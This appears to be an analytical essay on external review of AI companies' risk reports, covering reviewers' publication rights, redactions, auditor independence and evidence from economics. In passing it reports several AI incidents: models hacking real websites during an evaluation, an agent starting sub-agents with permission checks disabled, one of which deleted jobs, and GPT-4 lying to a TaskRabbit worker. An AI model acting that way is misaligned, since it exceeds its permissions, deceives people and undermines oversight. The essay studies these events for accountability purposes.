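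Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will consider sharing details when they matter enough. METR has also accepted confidentiality rules. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

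Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier. Some of the most dangerous details are in biology, so the public depends heavily on the reviewer there, yet SecureBio has the weakest right to speak. If it found the chapter unconvincing, Anthropic could refuse to let it publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. It could already let SecureBio publish its overall verdict without approval and require approval only for technical details.

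### OpenAI's narrower pilots

In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. One was that developers should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

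Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access is "not comparable" to the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff, who have six weeks on site from early December to study OpenAI's alignment tests. They take no payment from OpenAI, though it covers the computing costs.

Transluce controls its report, except that OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. So if Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers and a released model didn't, the public report could include only the reassuring result about the released model.

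Transluce has some protection against this. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can appeal to that committee over redactions. It will also publish a list of the access it requested and the access OpenAI refused, and it can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, so it can't finish before mid-March 2027. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including evidence for its findings, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the deal.

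Apollo is less free to report what employees say in interviews. It can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An unapproved employee who wanted to report something embarrassing therefore couldn't discuss it with Apollo until OpenAI was involved.

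METR's assignment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed. Goodfire will publish some findings, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire more of a consultant than a reviewer.

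OpenAI told critics that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. This is fair for a first attempt, but it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

| Review | Main limit on what the reviewer can publish | Can it tell readers about redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Each company approves the release of its own information and can withdraw first | Yes |
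| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Only a broad summary is public | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Redactions in narrow, agreed categories | Yes, and it can dispute them |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve publication | Anthropic has announced no such right |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Employees' statements need confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No results on internal-only models | Yes, if they affect its conclusions |

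### Random auditors in Gujarat

Better evidence on how a reviewer's terms affect its honesty comes from a study of factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories there with high pollution potential had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different system and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

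They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One kept the old system. In the other, the researchers changed the auditors' terms:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid every auditor the same fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, which they called back-checks.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors according to how accurate their readings were.

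Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on airborne particles. Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new terms were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

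Some auditors worked for factories in both groups, and they reported more honestly where the new terms applied. This suggests that the terms mattered more than the auditors' character. The researchers changed several terms at once, so it is unclear exactly how much each one contributed.

Nothing suggests that AI reviewers are inventing results as the Gujarat auditors did, and METR's donors already partly fill the role of a central fund. Random assignment and back-checks could also be adapted to AI reviews. An independent body could randomly assign qualified reviewers to companies, though it would have only a handful to choose from.

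Back-checks would be easier to copy. Suppose a developer redacts 50 passages, and a reviewer wrongly accepts the reasons for 5 of them. A second reviewer who examines 10 of the 50 at random has a 69% chance of seeing at least one of those 5. A first reviewer who knew this might take more care.

Other differences are harder to get around. Engineers can measure a chimney's smoke twice and compare the numbers, but two competent experts may honestly disagree about whether a redaction is material. The Gujarat regulator could also close a factory that broke the limits, so an honest report had consequences. And because the law required factories to accept an audit, the researchers could make the terms as strict as they liked without any factory refusing to take part.

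### Proposals for independent auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes several of the same protections for audits of AI companies. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

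Companies could correct factual errors in an audit but not unduly influence its conclusions. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report even if the public got a redacted one. A company could then hide an unfavourable finding from the public, but its directors couldn't later claim they didn't know about it. Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI's safety committee follows this pattern.

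Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Such a nonprofit could do the back-checks.

They would also grade each audit by how much assurance it gives. They consider the first of their four levels the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors would see more private information, rely less on what companies tell them and assess the company as a whole. A published grade would stop readers from mistaking a review of a company's documents for a full investigation. The grade would be more useful if it also recorded who could edit the report, because an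 auditor with excellent access may have limited rights to publish, as the OpenAI monitoring review shows.

Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the paper's many contributors, so some of the likely auditors helped draft the rules. This could lead them to favour standards they already meet. It also means the proposals come partly from people who know where negotiations with developers break down.

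### The price of stricter terms

The main argument against giving reviewers more freedom to report is that they have no right of access and need companies to agree to a review. METR let companies withdraw without being named because it wanted them to take part, and it got access to unreleased models at four of them. If it had insisted on naming companies that withdrew, some might have refused from the start, and the public would have learned nothing about their agents.

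Suppose four companies each have one serious problem, and a reviewer with access has a 60% chance of finding it. Under lenient terms, all four take part but keep half of the findings out of the public report, so the public learns of 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2 problems on average. Under strict terms, every finding is published, so the public learns of 1.2 problems on average if two companies take part and 0.6 if only one does.

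Under the lenient terms in this example, the companies also learn of 2.4 problems that they can then fix, compared with 1.2 if only two companies accept strict terms. Anyone who cares more about fixing problems than publicising them has good reason to prefer a reviewer with limited freedom to no reviewer.

However, the example assumes that readers know what the terms are. If they mistake a lenient review for a strict one, they will read the missing findings as good news. Companies' willingness to accept strict terms can also change. Before October 2026, Anthropic wanted more control over publication. It then gave up its veto over METR, a month after its chief executive made a public pledge. Laws such as the one in Illinois can make audits compulsory, so that a company can't respond to tougher terms by refusing an audit.

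Some protections also place very little burden on a developer. A reviewer could publish its contract terms, list the requests that the company refused and say where the company cut its text without revealing any pathogen, jailbreak or trade secret. Apollo and Transluce obtained much of this from OpenAI in November, even though their access fell well short of what Altman had promised. A reviewer could reasonably require these protections before taking part, even in a pilot, and save the harder bargaining for access and redactions.

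## Whether redactions are justified and what they have hidden

A reviewer who can read everything and publish freely still has to judge whether the developer's stated reason for a redaction is the real one. Developers often have two reasons to redact something and seldom say which was decisive.

### GPT-4 and the two reasons for secrecy

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is about 100 pages long but omits the model's architecture, including its size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the training method, and how the company built the dataset. In one sentence, OpenAI attributed all of these omissions to "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of large models, without specifying which reason applied to which detail.

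Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more forthcoming in an interview with The Verge that week. He said safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected this to change.

The real reason for withholding a detail matters because different reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. Competitors lose interest in a model's size as newer models replace it, long before a pathogen protocol becomes safe to publish. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 without having published its size. If competition was the main reason for withholding that figure, the reason had probably weakened considerably by then.

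OpenAI also said in the report that it planned to give further technical details to outside parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This was close to asking for a review of whether its omissions were justified. But OpenAI didn't name the outsiders, set a date or promise that they could tell the public what they thought.

Safety and commercial reasons for withholding a detail can also overlap. OpenAI worried in the same document that GPT-4 might speed up a race between developers and lead them to lower their safety standards. On that view, hiding a training technique from rivals protects the public as well as the company's profits. The worry may well be sincere, but if a reviewer accepts the argument without limits, almost every trade secret can be withheld on safety grounds. A better test is whether the developer would still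 withhold the detail if it had no competitors. It would presumably still withhold a pathogen protocol, but probably not GPT-4's size.

### What economists found in redacted company filings

There are too few AI risk reports to study developers' motives statistically, but American companies have redacted thousands of business contracts. Listed companies must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. For many years they needed the SEC's permission to redact a term, and had to argue that the term was immaterial, meaning unimportant to investors, and that publishing it would harm them competitively. SEC staff could read the full contract before deciding.

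Robert Verrecchia's theory of costly disclosure predicts that even fairly good companies will sometimes stay silent. He and Joseph Weber tested the idea on these filings in *Redacted Disclosure* (2006), comparing companies that redacted their contracts with companies that didn't. Companies in more competitive industries were more likely to redact, as one would expect if they were protecting secrets. Redaction also had a cost, because companies that redacted tended to have a wider gap between the buying and selling prices of their shares. Traders demand a wider gap when they fear someone else knows more than they do.

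Audra Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson found in *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (2016) that nearly 40% of companies selling shares to the public for the first time had redacted something from their filings. The shares of companies that redacted tended to rise more on the first day of trading, which means the companies had sold them for less than they could have. This also fits protecting secrets better than hiding bad news, because owners who hide bad news hope to get a higher price, and these owners accepted a lower one.

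Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su found evidence in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022) that companies redact contracts to hide bad news. To gauge whether managers were withholding bad news, they used short selling, in which traders bet that a share price will fall. They estimated how much short selling a company's visible characteristics would explain, and treated the rest as a rough measure of bad news that the public didn't yet have.

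Companies with more of this unexplained short selling asked for more redactions. The link was stronger where executives held more shares and options, where the risk of a lawsuit was lower, and where outside monitoring was weaker. Companies with both redactions and heavy unexplained short selling later performed worse and were more likely to have their share price collapse suddenly.

All three teams inferred motives from market behaviour, which is indirect evidence. Short sellers might have targeted some companies because the redactions made them suspicious. Still, the most reasonable reading is that companies redact for both reasons, and that some hid bad news even though a government office could read the full text. The problem was worse where fewer outsiders were watching, which is mildly encouraging for supporters of attestation.

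In 2019 the SEC stopped requiring companies to ask permission before redacting contracts they file. Companies now mark their own redactions, and SEC staff can demand the original later. California's rules for AI developers work in much the same way, except that investors have a financial reason to investigate a suspicious contract that they don't have for a redacted risk report.

### The incident Claude wanted published

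Some redactions in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) have an obvious security reason. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a list of ten controls that protect the company's model weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them and didn't identify the six. Knowing which controls are weak would help an attacker steal the weights, so the stated reason is easy to believe.

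Without the details, readers can't tell whether the caveats are trivial. But Anthropic said openly that its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states with previously unknown methods of attack. That is probably more useful to most readers than the details of any one caveat.

Anthropic also redacted an entire incident that bears on the alignment of its models, meaning how far they behave as their developers intend. The main public evidence that the incident matters is that one of Anthropic's models objected to the redaction.

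According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Claude took 24 minutes, and Anthropic printed its review, about two pages long, in the report.

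Claude called the section candid and largely faithful. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* adds that it found no statement it thought the authors knew to be false. It then made three criticisms:

- Part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The section relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, and this mechanism had failed repeatedly.
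- Some evaluations had leaked into the training data, which makes a model's good results on them less convincing.
- Anthropic had redacted in full an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about alignment. Claude argued that the company could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the section anyway and left the incident redacted. Lack of time may be an honest explanation for the first two gaps, but it is not a security reason. Readers cannot judge from Anthropic's reply to the third criticism whether an abstracted version would have been dangerous.

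Claude also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic disagreed about whether to raise the assessed level of misalignment risk. A company would not normally volunteer this, and it helps readers see that the "low" rating was a contested judgement.

### A developer's own model as a reviewer

Claude began by declaring a conflict of interest, since it was a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. This conflict is more serious than the usual one between a consultant and a client. Mythos 5 was one of the two main models whose alignment the section assessed. If it had been hiding bad intentions, it would have had a reason to approve a reassuring report, so its approval is least reliable in the case readers most need to rule out.

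The reviewer was Claude, a model that Anthropic trained. Anthropic also wrote its instructions, chose what it could read and decided whether to publish the review. Under the ISO definition of independence, the review therefore counts as a statement by the developer. Claude cannot resign, talk to a journalist or check a month later whether the company fixed anything.

However, Claude could search far more internal material than most outside reviewers have seen. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the same section for METR in October using only the internal version of the report. A model that can search a company's messages and code in 24 minutes may find a contradiction that a person with a few weeks and one document would miss.

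Claude's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise, because a reviewer with a conflict of interest has less reason to invent criticisms. Suppose that 20 out of 100 redactions are excessive, and that Claude objects to 40% of the excessive ones and 10% of the justified ones. Half of its 16 objections would be right, so an objection would raise the chance that a redaction is excessive from 20% to 50%. If Claude didn't object, the chance would fall only to about 14%. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones. A developer could measure them by asking independent experts to judge the same passages.

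An outside reviewer with the full text could also settle this dispute. Claude claimed that an abstracted account could have been published, and the reviewer could test that by writing one. If Anthropic then objected to a sentence, the two sides could argue about that sentence instead of the whole incident.

Jurkovic and colleagues had the internal report, which was probably enough for their review, but their agreement let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could also have requested an outside review of the risk report. In August, thezvi noted that the Trust had not requested one.

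### Eleven months without biological filters

The most serious disclosure in the August report was that the classifiers Anthropic uses to stop people from getting help with biological weapons did not work on some platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Classifiers are automated filters that read conversations and block dangerous ones. They failed on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. Anthropic had left this out of its February report because it did not know about the failure.

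The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the attackers it worries about. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a warning when a conversation should have triggered the filters.

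Anthropic's February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August the company raised its February estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. Its estimate of misalignment risk also rose from very low to low, but for different reasons.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed during the period for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most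 conversations were short.

This is decent evidence, but it has one weakness. Anthropic admits in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's conversations would have looked like part of an exercise, and staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. If five of the 378 had come from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. Staff might not have recognised one even if they had read it, since a red-teamer's job is to ask dangerous questions.

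### Why a check of redactions would have missed it

A redaction removes something that the authors knew and wrote down. The filter gap was missing from both the full and public versions of the February report, so a reviewer could have truthfully certified every redaction in it and still endorsed a risk level that was too low.

No published outside review had covered that part of the report anyway. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which did not cover biological weapons. The biological chapters show how easily careful authors can examine the wrong weakness. Anthropic's February report included a section on evidence about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", but at the time tens of thousands of contractors had no working filters on their access and so did not need a jailbreak.

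An assurance checklist might not have helped much either. If a reviewer had asked whether the filters covered all traffic, Anthropic's staff would probably have said yes in good faith. The question might have prompted someone to check, as METR's question about chain-of-thought training did in 2025, but a reviewer can't count on that.

Testing the filters would have been more reliable. A reviewer with an ordinary contractor's account could have sent a harmless message that should set them off and noticed that nothing happened. A reviewer who asked for the number of warnings from each platform should have noticed that one very busy platform had produced none. Both checks are quick, and neither requires reading redacted passages. But someone has to include the contractors' platforms in the list of things to test, and Anthropic had not thought of them.

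Anthropic sensibly concluded that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Some evidence supports this. According to thezvi, Anthropic ran an evaluation 141,006 times with unintended access to the internet, and in three incidents the models hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

Sometimes the records a reviewer would need don't exist. The blog commentary on the August report describes an employee's AI agent that started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but nobody had logged what it did, so even an outside reviewer with unlimited access couldn't verify that explanation.

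### Claims that outsiders could test later

A few earlier safety claims rested on evidence that the public could examine only later. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). OpenAI held back the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Outsiders got a much smaller version and some samples, so they couldn't judge how convincing the full model was.

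OpenAI released the full model that November. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for a version about a quarter of the size. The scores supported the claim that GPT-2 could write convincing text, though the improvement with size was modest. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This doesn't prove that the original fear of misuse was wrong, because the full model had been available for very little of that time and convincing fakes may go unnoticed.

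Missing details can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI described a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The model had persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. Many people took this to mean that GPT-4 had decided by itself to hire and deceive a human. The centre's fuller account showed that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. GPT-4 did write the lie, but it had much more help with the task than OpenAI's short version implied. OpenAI had no obvious security reason to leave this out, and a few more sentences would have prevented the misunderstanding.

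Anthropic's April 2026 claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws has held up reasonably well. Maintainers have since fixed enough of them to show that the model finds real flaws, although they rated them less severe than Claude did.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Less than three months later, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this claim with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

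The public sentence therefore fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The omission mattered because the uncertainty affected how close the company was to a danger threshold. It is also hard to see how publishing that uncertainty would have helped an attacker or a competitor.

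METR, which could see the withheld evidence, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which called part of the claim into question.

METR published a longer study of the acceleration on the same day. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The figure was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of test results, compared with 1.7 in the company's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model.

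The figure rose because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone using only released models would have underestimated the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's published report did include some data points for internal models. Anthropic could evidently allow some results from unreleased models to be published without explaining how it had achieved them.

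Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR acknowledges its report doesn't make the evidence transparent. The cuts included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might slow AI research. METR told readers that it had seen no sign of major obstacles in the next 12 months, but that it wasn't confident and that its view had changed several times during the work. Readers have very little information about why it changed.

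Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the information was commercially sensitive and risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the dangers that METR was worried about.

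OpenAI gave much the same two reasons in 2023, but McCandlish also explained how publication could cause harm and admitted a trade-off. The roadmap argument is fairly strong for withholding a description of which uses of AI speed up research the most. It is weaker for withholding evidence that the speed-up might soon run into obstacles, because a list of unsolved problems is less useful to a rival than a list of solutions. Such a list could still show a rival where to concentrate its effort.

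METR had the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and did so. It could also have sorted the redacted details into those that would help other developers go faster and those that were only commercially sensitive. Anthropic could then have published some of the commercially sensitive details once they had become less sensitive, perhaps after a year.
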